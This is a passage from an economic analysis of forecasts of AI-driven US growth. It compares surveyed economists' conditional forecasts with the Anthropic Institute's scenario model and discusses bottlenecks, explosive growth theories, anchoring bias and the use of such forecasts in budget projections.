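| 90 percent | 16.6 percent | 35.9 percent |

Real economies would fall between the two columns. A paralegal can't quickly become an electrician, but the surveyed economists expect 55 percent of adults to still be in the labor force in 2050 under rapid progress. Even with an elasticity as low as 0.5, automating most tasks within fifteen years would produce double-digit growth. Moll and Imas's baseline corresponds to automating between 30 and 50 percent of tasks.

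### Which bottlenecks survive the premise

Because the rapid scenario includes automated research and capable robots, it removed some common bottlenecks before respondents answered.

| Constraint | What the rapid scenario changes | What could still slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Too few researchers | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months | Experiments and trials that take time however clever the researcher is |
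| Hands-on work, such as repairs | Robots can do much of it by 2030 | The number of robots that factories can build |
| Aging population | Machines can replace many of the missing workers | The same shortage of robots |
| Energy, chips and construction | Better designs and, eventually, robot builders | Land, raw materials and construction time |
| Reorganization of firms | AI can run a company as well as a skilled chief executive | Owners who won't hand over control |
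| Regulation | Nothing directly | Permits, licenses and legal liability |
| Demand for human contact | Nothing | Customers who want a person |

Aging is the reason for slow growth that fits the rapid-progress scenario worst. A shrinking workforce limits output when people do most of the work, but it matters much less if machines can do that work as cheaply. An economist who gave aging as a reason for slow growth in 2050 under rapid progress would be assuming either that few robots exist or that they are worse than those in the scenario. The published summaries don't include how many economists, if any, applied this reason to the rapid scenario.

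Physical constraints remain, but they weaken with time. If 100,000 capable robots are at work in 2030 and their number doubles every year, there will be about 100 million by 2040. If it doubles every three years, there will be only 3.2 million by 2045, about 2 percent of the size of today's US labor force. The scenario doesn't indicate which rate is more realistic. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has argued that advanced AI would set off an "industrial explosion." Vasco Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show only that one is possible and provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

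Regulation, slow adoption and people's preference for other people are the constraints that hold up best under rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues cite research by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn showing that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to reshape an economy. But people had to learn how to use most past technologies, and rapidly advancing AI could do much of the installation, training and management itself. That wouldn't remove laws or preferences. A country could require a human doctor to sign every prescription even if the doctor adds nothing, and parents might pay for a human teacher for the same reason people pay to watch human athletes.

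Weak links alone don't explain the economists' forecasts. Their medians imply that the 2050 economy would be about 40 percent larger with rapid progress than with slow progress. By the formulas above, machines would have taken over only 16 to 29 percent of the tasks that people would still do under slow progress, even though AI would have surpassed people at most of those tasks twenty years earlier. If growth instead reached 6 percent a year in the 2030s, the range would be 26 to 45 percent. The formulas are crude, but they suggest that economists who accept the premise must also expect law, custom or a shortage of machines to keep people doing most of their current tasks until the middle of the century.

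Growth could also boom in the 2030s and then fall back once a weak link stopped output from rising further, in which case the survey's dates would have missed the boom. Moll and Imas's question, how much richer the country will be, would have distinguished economists who expected such a boom from those who expected none.

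## A growth model that reaches 15 percent: the Anthropic Institute scenarios

The surveyed economists used their judgment to estimate the effects of rapid AI progress. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies how much work AI does and calculates the growth that would follow, for the years up to 2030. In the most dramatic of its three scenarios, growth reaches the 15 percent a year mentioned earlier.

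The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. The institute's parent company, Anthropic, sells AI systems, so there is reason to look closely at the assumptions. But Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and Acemoglu and Moll, who both expect far less growth, commented on a draft. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the company didn't ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

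### How the model works

The model divides the economy into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as one contract review. A worker or a machine performs each instance. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another (the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5). AI can take on tasks only in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 percent of US workers. The model has no advanced robots, so AI doesn't directly affect jobs like construction and cleaning.

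AI's effect on productivity is approximately

TFP gain ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks within AI's reach × share of their instances that AI performs × gain per instance

This is almost the formula that Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, used. The gain per instance is a natural logarithm, so 0.8 means that productivity rises by a factor of e^0.8 ≈ 2.2. With the paper's inputs for 2030, the formula gives

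modest scenario: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7 percent

extreme scenario: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 14 percent

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also attracts capital. A firm that automates a task needs computers for work that used to require only labor. This extra demand for capital raises its return, which brings in more investment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the rental price of capital.

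Workers who lose cognitive jobs produce nothing while they look for work elsewhere. Wages in cognitive jobs fall only gradually, so firms lay people off instead of paying them less. Searching outside one's own field is much less effective than searching within it, and growing occupations take time to post new jobs.

Innovation contributes little to the 15 percent growth rate, which doesn't depend on having large numbers of AI scientists. Research receives a share of GDP, so a richer economy does more research, but new ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, TFP growth from new ideas rises only from 1.00 to about 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

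### The three scenarios

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI can do about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and it does those tasks 10 percent of the time, which amounts to 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent figure comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The 10 percent figure draws on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms reported using AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work.

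The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of their instances that AI performs | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all work that AI performs | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
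| Share of AI's work that it does without a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of all work, equal to almost half of today's cognitive work. In the modest scenario, new tasks appear at a rate that matches an estimate for the United States between 1987 and 2017.

The next table gives the results for January 2030. Average growth over 2025–2029, the period used in the economists' survey, is calculated from the paper's GDP figures.

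| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Growth over the latest 12 months | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Average yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0 percent | 2.3 percent | 3.6 percent | 7.9 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
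| Labor's share of income | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the US rate of 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Growth in the extreme scenario would be unprecedented. Wages for cognitive work end up 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while other workers' wages are 34 percent higher because those workers have become relatively scarce. Workers' total earnings are about the same as they would have been without AI, so nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of capital.

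TFP growth in the extreme scenario is 7.3 percent a year, 6.3 points above normal, while GDP growth is 13.4 points above normal. More than half of the extra growth therefore comes from additional capital. The surveyed economists instead expected about two thirds of the extra productivity growth to come from TFP.

### Comparing the model with the survey

The 15.4 percent rate applies to a single year, whereas the survey asked for five-year averages. To compare the two, suppose that the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, and then add the 32.4 percent gain:

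1.02⁵ × 1.324 ≈ 1.46 ≈ 1.079⁵

Average growth is 7.9 percent a year, still more than double the economists' median of 3.3 percent under rapid progress. The economists' forecast is close to the substantial scenario and implies an economy about 6.5 percent larger than steady growth of 2 percent would produce. Interpolation between the modest and substantial scenarios suggests that AI would be doing roughly a tenth of all work in such an economy at the start of 2030.

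For 2045–2049, the model can't test the economists' forecasts because it ends in 2030.

The survey's rapid scenario describes more capable AI than the model's extreme scenario does, but it leaves adoption open.

| | Survey's rapid scenario | Model's extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Date | End of 2030 | Start of 2030 |
| Cognitive work | AI surpasses people at most tasks | About 80 percent is within AI's reach |
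| Physical work | Robots can do most of it | Unchanged |
| Research | AI does years of work in days, weeks or months | Hardly faster by 2030 |
| Adoption | Each respondent decides | AI performs 60 percent of the work within its reach |

So an economist could accept everything in the rapid scenario and still reject the extreme one.

The extreme scenario and the economists' forecasts are closer when we compare the size of the economy instead of its growth rate. In the extreme scenario, AI has made GDP 32 percent larger by 2030, and labor's share of income is 45 percent. The surveyed economists' medians for 2050 imply an economy about 40 percent larger with rapid progress than with slow progress, and labor's share with rapid progress is also 45 percent. The starting points differ somewhat, but the economists seem to expect rapid progress to lead to something like the extreme scenario twenty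 years later.

Korinek and colleagues also asked the public about the model's inputs. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. Respondents did not have to forecast growth. When Korinek and colleagues ran the complete sets of answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, which implies average growth of about 3.7 percent over 2025–2029. A quarter of the respondents gave answers that imply growth of roughly 10 percent or more in the final year. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.5 percent.

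Whether people forecast less growth than their own beliefs about AI imply depends on how the poll measures those beliefs. The typical cognitive worker's choices from a list of eight tasks imply that AI could do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same group gave a median of 27 percent. Scaling the effect down to match the lower figure would leave GDP about 3 percent larger and average growth at 2.7 percent, close to the direct forecast.

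### What would bring 15 percent down to 3.5

In the model, growth depends more on how fast AI takes over work than on how much it has already taken over. In the extreme scenario, the paper's adoption curves have AI doing about 17 percent of all work in January 2029 and 30 percent a year later. GDP grows by roughly 1 percent for each additional 1 percent of the economy's work that AI does, so a 13-point jump in one year produces a boom.

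The table shows the effect of changing one part of the extreme scenario at a time. Except for the top row, the figures are rough calculations from the paper's equations, with an allowance for unemployment.

| Change to the extreme scenario | Growth in the year to January 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4 percent |
| AI makes the work it performs only 35 percent more productive | About 11 percent |
| Half of AI's work still involves a worker, and one new human task appears for every two that AI automates | About 11 percent |
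| AI's reach stays at 14 percent of all tasks | About 5 percent |
| AI performs only 12 percent of the work within its reach | About 3.5 percent |

Of these changes, only slower adoption brings growth down to 3.5 percent by itself. AI could still affect half of all tasks, but firms would use it for only a slightly larger share of them than in 2026. If AI stopped learning new tasks but spread as quickly as in the extreme scenario, growth would still more than double.

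With growth of 3.5 percent, AI takes over about 1.3 percent of the economy's work each year, a tenth of the pace in the extreme scenario. At that rate, AI would need around two decades to reach a 30 percent share. This steady pace could also explain why the surveyed economists' forecasts rise by similar amounts for 2030 and 2050. But it would be unusual, because new technologies tend to spread slowly at first and then speed up, as AI does in the model.

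It is unclear which pace of adoption is more realistic. Korinek and colleagues point out that people have recently adopted chatbots faster than the extreme scenario requires, but that most earlier technologies spread much more slowly. People who use a chatbot only occasionally also hand over far less than 60 percent of the work it could do.

### How much capital the boom needs

Capital could hold growth back too. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different elasticities of capital supply, which measure how strongly the supply of capital responds to its rental price. An elasticity of 1 means the supply grows by 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in that price. The average growth rates are again calculated from the paper's GDP figures.

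| Elasticity of capital supply | Extra capital by 2030 | Extra GDP | Average yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Average wage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 percent | 21 percent | 6.0 percent | −9 percent |
| 3 (main version) | 56 percent | 32 percent | 7.9 percent | +10 percent |
| 6 | 67 percent | 37 percent | 8.7 percent | +18 percent |
| Unlimited | 82 percent | 43 percent | 9.6 percent | +30 percent |

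Average growth stays well above the economists' forecast even at the lowest elasticity. Scarce capital affects wages more than growth, and wages fall because workers lose tasks to machines without getting enough new machines to work with.

But every row requires enormous investment. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so making it 56 percent larger costs almost two years of GDP. Firms would have to build nearly all of this between mid-2026 and January 2030, so the additional investment would average over half of GDP a year, on top of the 24 percent the model's economy needs for ordinary growth and replacement. Foreign savers could pay for part of it, but Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption allows for more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide.

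If the country instead invested an extra 10 percent of GDP each year, which would still be a huge boom, the capital stock would be about 10 percent larger than normal by 2030. Extending the pattern in the table suggests that GDP would also be about 10 percent larger, with average growth close to 4 percent. Firms would also have too few machines for AI to do 30 percent of the economy's work. An economist who expects strong demand for AI could therefore still forecast growth not far above the survey's median because they doubt that anyone can build data centers and power plants fast enough.

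This calculation may be too pessimistic because the model treats all capital alike. If better chips let each dollar of computing equipment do far more work, AI would need less investment. But the model also leaves out an effect that would make capital more expensive. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so investors would have to offer them a higher return. Korinek and colleagues think this could raise the return substantially and plan to include it in a later version.

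### Older arguments for explosive growth

In the model, AI's boost to growth comes from handing work over to machines, and at some point no cognitive work is left to hand over. By the formula in the previous section, machines that take over 62.4 percent of all tasks would multiply output by about

1 / (1 − 0.624)² ≈ 7

if every displaced worker found another job. Growth would then slow down unless robots started to take over physical work or AI sped up research. Older theories describe growth that doesn't run out in this way.

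*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output above 30 percent a year, fast enough to double the world economy in less than three years. In Davidson's account, growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years because more output could support more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened once people in richer societies began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra workers. AI could restore it, since a company can use its profits to buy more AI workers.

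The loop is powerful because of increasing returns to scale. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce about twice as much with the same technology. If some of the additional workers also improve the technology, output more than doubles. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes this as one of three main sources of explosive growth, along with the speed at which the AI workforce could expand and the jump in output when automation happens within a short period. The Anthropic Institute's model mostly covers the last of these.

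*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a guide to growth models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, covers what happens when AI automates both production and research. As the previous section showed, automating production alone can make growth fast but constant. If the machines also do research, each one produces more as their number grows, and the growth rate keeps increasing. The economy might take 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, and so on. Any number of these doublings would fit within 40 years, so something that the equations leave out, such as a shortage of land or energy, would have to stop the process.

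A narrower version of the loop concerns AI research alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. This would require AI to do more kinds of research tasks and to do them with less computing. Each improvement must more than double whenever total research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort yields 3.45 doublings in the range of tasks and 1.07 in computing efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training new models.

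Korinek and colleagues exclude this feedback, so they probably underestimate AI's effect on innovation. Even so, the feedback might change growth before 2030 less than one would expect, because faster AI research would mainly expand what AI can do and make it more productive. Firms would still need to adopt it and pay for the machines.

### Objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. They found none decisive, but concluded that nobody should be highly confident in explosive growth, because governments may respond strongly and because land, energy and capital may be hard to expand quickly.

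Reviewers of the Anthropic Institute's model disagreed about whether it overstates or understates AI's effects. Anthropic reports that some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. More than one thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

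The more basic limitation is that the most important inputs are assumptions. In the model, growth reaches 15 percent if AI takes over 13 percent of the economy's work in a single year, but the model can't show that this will happen. This distinction is easily lost in news coverage. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* described nearly $44 trillion in US output in 2030 as a model's projection. That figure matches the extreme scenario, while output in the modest scenario is $34.1 trillion.

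Moll and Imas use the same model to support their case against double-digit growth, since only the extreme scenario reaches 10 percent. This is weak evidence for their side as well, because the number of scenarios below 10 percent depends on which ones Korinek and colleagues chose to present.

### The wager on 15 percent growth

Moll's bet with MacAskill, described in the previous section, concerns almost the same growth rate as the extreme scenario. They agreed on the terms in August 2026. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, output per person counts only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or related risks.

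Growth in the extreme scenario would be just enough for MacAskill to win his bet. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so their 15.4 percent is 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. Subtracting about 0.3 points for population growth leaves roughly 16 percent per person, slightly above the bet's threshold of 15 percent. With the lowest elasticity of capital supply, growth would probably peak at around 11 percent by January 2030, and MacAskill would need faster growth than that before the bet ends in 2033.

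An earlier bet set a higher threshold but allowed much more time. Under the terms published in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins if world output or energy use rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Ted Sanders took the other side, also at odds of four to one.

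## Whether past growth rates anchored the answers

Respondents to the 2025–26 survey saw a graph of past growth while making their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that its prominence may have led people to rely too heavily on history. If so, the economists' forecast of 3.5 percent is partly a result of the questionnaire's design. The researchers didn't test this, but answers to the other questions and respondents' written reasons provide some evidence.

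### What respondents saw

The GDP graph showed growth as a five-year average, the same form respondents had to answer in, and its latest point was about 2.4 percent. Five-year averages smooth out booms and recessions, so past growth looks steadier than it was from year to year. The charts in the published paper start around 1980. If respondents saw the same period, the graph left out the postwar boom.

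The question also explained annualized change with the example of an economy that grows by 2.5 percent one year and 2.9 percent the next, or about 2.7 percent a year. The economists' unconditional median of 2.5 percent is close to all three figures. But in the question on labor productivity, a similar example worked out to −0.26 percent a year, and the economists' unconditional median for 2030 was still 2.0 percent, close to the recent rate of 1.94 percent. So if any displayed numbers influenced the economists, they were probably those in the historical series, not the worked example.

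Respondents may also have anchored on their own earlier answers. They forecast growth in 2026 before later periods, and the long-run question lists the unconditional forecast first and the rapid scenario last. Whether or not they see a graph, someone who has just entered 2.5 percent may adjust upwards from there and stop too soon.

For some of the other measures in the survey, the economists' forecasts were very far from the recent figures they were shown. The table compares each measure's recent value with the median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress. For work hours, the recent value is the midpoint of the range given in the question.

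| Measure | Recent value, percent | 2050, rapid, percent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.39 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.94 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| TFP growth | 0.97 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1.0 | 15 | 15 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35 | 62 | 19 |

A visible number clearly doesn't anchor forecasts by itself. But the last two measures are new and rising fast, while the growth rates have hardly changed over decades of data. The economists seem to have given more weight to the past where they had more data. A careful forecaster would do the same, but we would also expect this pattern if a long, flat line on a graph anchors forecasts more strongly than a single figure.

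The survey's best evidence of anchoring is in the TFP forecasts. For 2050 under rapid progress, the AI experts' median forecast for GDP growth is 1.8 percentage points higher than the economists', yet both groups' median for TFP growth is 2.5 percent. The public's is also 2.5 percent, and the superforecasters' is 2.2 percent. Most people outside economics have no intuition for TFP, so they may have started from the recent rate of about 1 percent and raised it by what seemed a generous amount. The AI experts could have had another reason, since an economy that adds machines very quickly can grow fast without much more TFP growth, but the public is less likely to have had this in mind.

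### Who relied on past growth

Superforecasters were the only group to cite past growth more often than any other reason, both for their GDP forecasts and for their TFP forecasts. Their unconditional TFP forecast was 1.0 percent for both 2030 and 2050, almost exactly the recent rate. Economists also mentioned past growth often, but based their TFP forecasts on it mainly in the slow scenario, where AI advances least. AI policy researchers emphasized past TFP growth less than the other groups did.

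Superforecasters expected slightly more growth from rapid progress than economists did in the first survey, and slightly less in LEAP. They should expect less than economists if relying on the past kept forecasts low. Even their TFP forecast more than doubles under rapid progress.

The written explanations show that forecasts based on past growth can differ widely depending on which period the forecaster starts from. One superforecaster took 2 percent as customary growth, added 3 points for AI, and got 5 percent for 2030 under rapid progress. For 2050, the same person started from US growth between 1949 and 1969, which they put at 5.3 percent, and roughly doubled it to 10.4 percent. The 2050 forecast is three times the economists' median.

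Another superforecaster expected rapid progress to bring an economic boom "like no other" by 2030, but would have been surprised only if it added less than 2 percentage points to growth. Adding 2 points would bring growth to about 4 percent, which would only match the postwar boom. Anchoring should produce this kind of mismatch between words and numbers, but the 2 points were a minimum, not a best guess, and the forecaster called the figures "just guesses."

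Some economists forecast moderate growth in 2050 for a reason that has little to do with anchoring. Karger and colleagues published nine explanations of GDP forecasts, five of them by economists. Three of these economists thought that AI's main boost to growth would or might be over by the late 2040s. One compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers, and expected most of its effect on the level of output to occur within 25 years. Another, who forecast exactly 3.5 percent for 2050 under rapid progress, explained that growth is fastest while firms are adopting a technology, so if adoption peaked between 2040 and 2045, growth could be much lower in the following five years.

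Some economists reasoned that the survey's dates might have missed a boom, a possibility raised in earlier sections. We can't tell from five explanations how common this view is, especially since a language model selected them for the quality of their arguments. This view also doesn't account for the forecasts for 2030, when adoption would have barely begun.

### What the anchoring experiments found

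Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Participants could all see that the number was arbitrary, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

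Experts are also susceptible to anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had real estate agents visit a house and estimate its value. The agents received the same detailed information except for the asking price, which was $65,900 for some and $83,900 for others. The two groups' average estimates differed by about 41 percent of the gap between the asking prices. The figure was 48 percent for business students, so professional experience helped only a little. Few agents named the asking price as one of their main considerations.

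An asking price contains some information about a house, so the agents weren't necessarily wrong to use it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested a number that contained no information about the case. Legal professionals rolled a pair of loaded dice before recommending a prison sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 recommended 5.3 months on average, and those who rolled a 9 recommended 7.8. The 2.5-month difference is about 42 percent of the 6-point gap between the rolls.

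It is unclear how well these results apply to the survey. Respondents spent eight hours on average and had to explain their forecasts, which should encourage second thoughts. But they also had to give more than 200 numbers about economic outcomes and policies, so even someone who did nothing else in those eight hours had little more than two minutes for each. The prizes went to the best explanations, but a respondent could write a good explanation for an anchored forecast. The agents' answers also suggest that people may not notice an anchor's influence, in which case their written explanations won't reveal it.

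Even so, the experiments help to judge how much anchoring could explain. Suppose that each forecast is a mixture of the displayed rate and the rate the respondent would have given without it:

forecast = a × displayed rate + (1 − a) × unanchored rate

If a is 0.41, as it was for the real estate agents, the economists' 3.5 percent corresponds to an unanchored forecast of

(3.5 − 0.41 × 2.4) / 0.59 ≈ 4.3 percent

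That is a meaningful difference, and it would put the typical economist within Moll and Imas's range of 4 to 5 percent, which is still far below explosive growth. Anchoring would reduce a forecast of 10 percent to 3.5 percent only if a were about 0.86, twice as high as in the experiments with experts. Anchoring of ordinary strength could therefore lower forecasts by perhaps one percentage point. The formula is crude, since the pull may be stronger when the anchor is a number that people already trust.

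### Errors about compound growth

People also tend to underestimate compound growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked participants to extend a series that grew exponentially, and most of their estimates were far too low.

This error probably doesn't explain the economists' low growth rates, and it might even raise them. Suppose a respondent imagines an economy ten times as large after 25 years and converts that to a yearly rate. Dividing the 900 percent increase by 25 gives 36 percent a year, but the correct answer is only 9.6 percent, because each year's growth builds on the last. The error would also raise the forecast of someone who starts from a rate and underestimates how large the economy would become, because a high rate would seem less extraordinary than it is. This fits Moll and Imas's suspicion that people would forecast less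 growth if they thought about levels first.

### When relying on the past is reasonable

Unlike a number on a wheel, past growth is evidence about future growth. A base rate is how often, or how strongly, something has happened in similar cases, and good forecasters usually start from one. Relying on a base rate is an error only when they give it too much weight.

The US growth record provides an unusually good base rate. Output per person has grown by close to 2 percent a year for more than a century, while electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet each changed how people live. Many of these technologies seemed revolutionary when they arrived, but none changed the long-run growth rate much for long. One interpretation is that growth stayed near 2 percent because such technologies kept arriving, and that it would have slowed without them. If so, AI might keep growth at 2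 percent for another few decades rather than raise it. Anyone who predicts faster growth has to explain why AI would raise the long-run rate when electricity didn't.

The reply is that the rapid scenario itself explains why growth could depart from its past rate. Earlier machines took over some tasks, and people moved to the many tasks that machines couldn't do. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, so people have far fewer tasks to move to. The historical record contains no such case. Growth also looks less steady over a longer period. Output per person barely grew for most of history, and a forecaster in 1750 who relied on the previous thousand years would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

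A simple calculation shows how the premise should change the weight on history. Suppose a forecaster has two estimates of future growth, one from history and one from a growth model, and each has a standard deviation that measures how unreliable it is. If the errors are independent, the best combination gives history the weight

w = (1 / s₁²) / (1 / s₁² + 1 / s₂²)

where s₁ is the standard deviation for history and s₂ the one for the model. Let history suggest growth of 2.4 percent, give or take 1 point, and let the model suggest 10 percent, give or take 5. History then gets 96 percent of the weight, and the combined forecast is 2.7 percent. Now suppose that rapid AI progress makes history as unreliable as the model, so that both standard deviations are 5. Each gets half of the weight, and the forecast rises to 6.2 percent. The forecaster also becomes much less certain, with a combined standard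 deviation of 3.5 points instead of 1.

The economists' uncertainty grew far less than this. The gap between their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for 2050 widens by less than a third, from 4.6 points in the unconditional case to 6.0 under rapid progress. They seem to have treated history as almost as good a guide to a world with extremely capable AI as to the world they expect. That could be anchoring, but an economist who is confident that regulation or a shortage of robots would limit growth could give the same narrow range, because those constraints would still apply under the scenario.

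The defense of the base rate therefore depends on the argument about bottlenecks. An economist who applies the historical rate to the rapid scenario needs some reason, other than the long record of similar growth rates, to think that whatever kept growth near 2 percent would continue to do so. Slow adoption and regulation are possible reasons.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

People who trust an old trend for too long can underestimate change, as recent AI forecasts show. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic.

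Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but several were still far too low. As a member of LEAP, Todd predicted in 2025 that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, when they had already reached $100 billion by July.

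Todd gives two reasons for the errors, both similar to the problems discussed above. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued. Todd also thought of progress in benchmark scores as additive, but the same amount of progress that raises a score from 2 to 4 percent may later raise it from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

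Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for several benchmarks with the 2025 results. The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, at 40 percent compared with a result of 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the result was 20 percentage points higher than the forecast.

These forecasts concern capabilities and revenue, not GDP. The cautious forecasters have been right about GDP so far. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that there hasn't been one. The errors also matter more for the unconditional forecasts than for the conditional ones. If economists underestimate AI progress, the 14 percent probability they give the rapid scenario is probably too low. But the conditional question tells them to assume that progress, so underestimating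 it shouldn't affect their answer unless the same habit of staying close to an old trend after conditions have changed also shapes how they think about growth.

### How an experiment could isolate anchoring

Karger and colleagues gave all their respondents historical data, so their survey can't show what people would have forecast without it. The poll commissioned by Korinek and colleagues is a rough substitute. Members of the public were asked about AI's abilities and use instead of growth, and their answers implied faster growth than the public's direct forecasts in the 2025–26 survey. This is consistent with anchoring, but the two surveys also differed in their respondents, their timing, and what respondents had to assume.

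A proper test would randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question. One group would see the usual graph, and another would see none. A third could see a graph that includes the postwar boom, or one for a country that grew by 8 percent a year for decades. Economists already know these histories, so the graphs would give them almost no new information. If their forecasts under rapid AI progress still differed between the groups, the graphs would be influencing them in a way that is hard to justify.

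If the forecasts didn't differ, anchoring would still be possible, because economists also know the historical growth rate. To help address this, half of the respondents could forecast growth under rapid progress first, so that they couldn't adjust from their own unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent. Others could estimate the size of the economy in 2050 instead of a growth rate.

The test wouldn't need a huge sample. With two equal groups, the smallest difference that an experiment would detect four times out of five is roughly

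4 × standard deviation / √(respondents per group)

The middle half of the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress runs from 3.0 to 4.5 percent, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, excluding the few extreme answers. With 34 economists in each group, about as many as the survey had in total, the experiment could detect a difference of around 0.75 points. This is close to the 0.8 points that anchoring would account for if it affected the economists as strongly as it did the real estate agents.

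## What the conditional forecasts tell policymakers

A budget office could use the conditional forecasts to check whether its plans would still work if AI progress is rapid. It shouldn't put growth of 3.5 percent into its main projection, because economists expect that rate only in the rapid-progress scenario, which most of them consider unlikely.

### How official projections treat AI

CBO (2026) aims its projections at the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. They therefore include only a small productivity boost from AI, which makes output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI (Bove 2026, *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out*). The surveyed economists seem to expect a larger effect, because their unconditional growth forecast is half a percentage point higher than their forecast under slow progress, a scenario in which AI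 is already a useful assistant.

A projection of the middle outcome can't show what would happen in an unlikely scenario, however large its effects. CBO also publishes ranges. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. But a one-year range doesn't show legislators how taxes and debt would develop if AI changed growth for decades.

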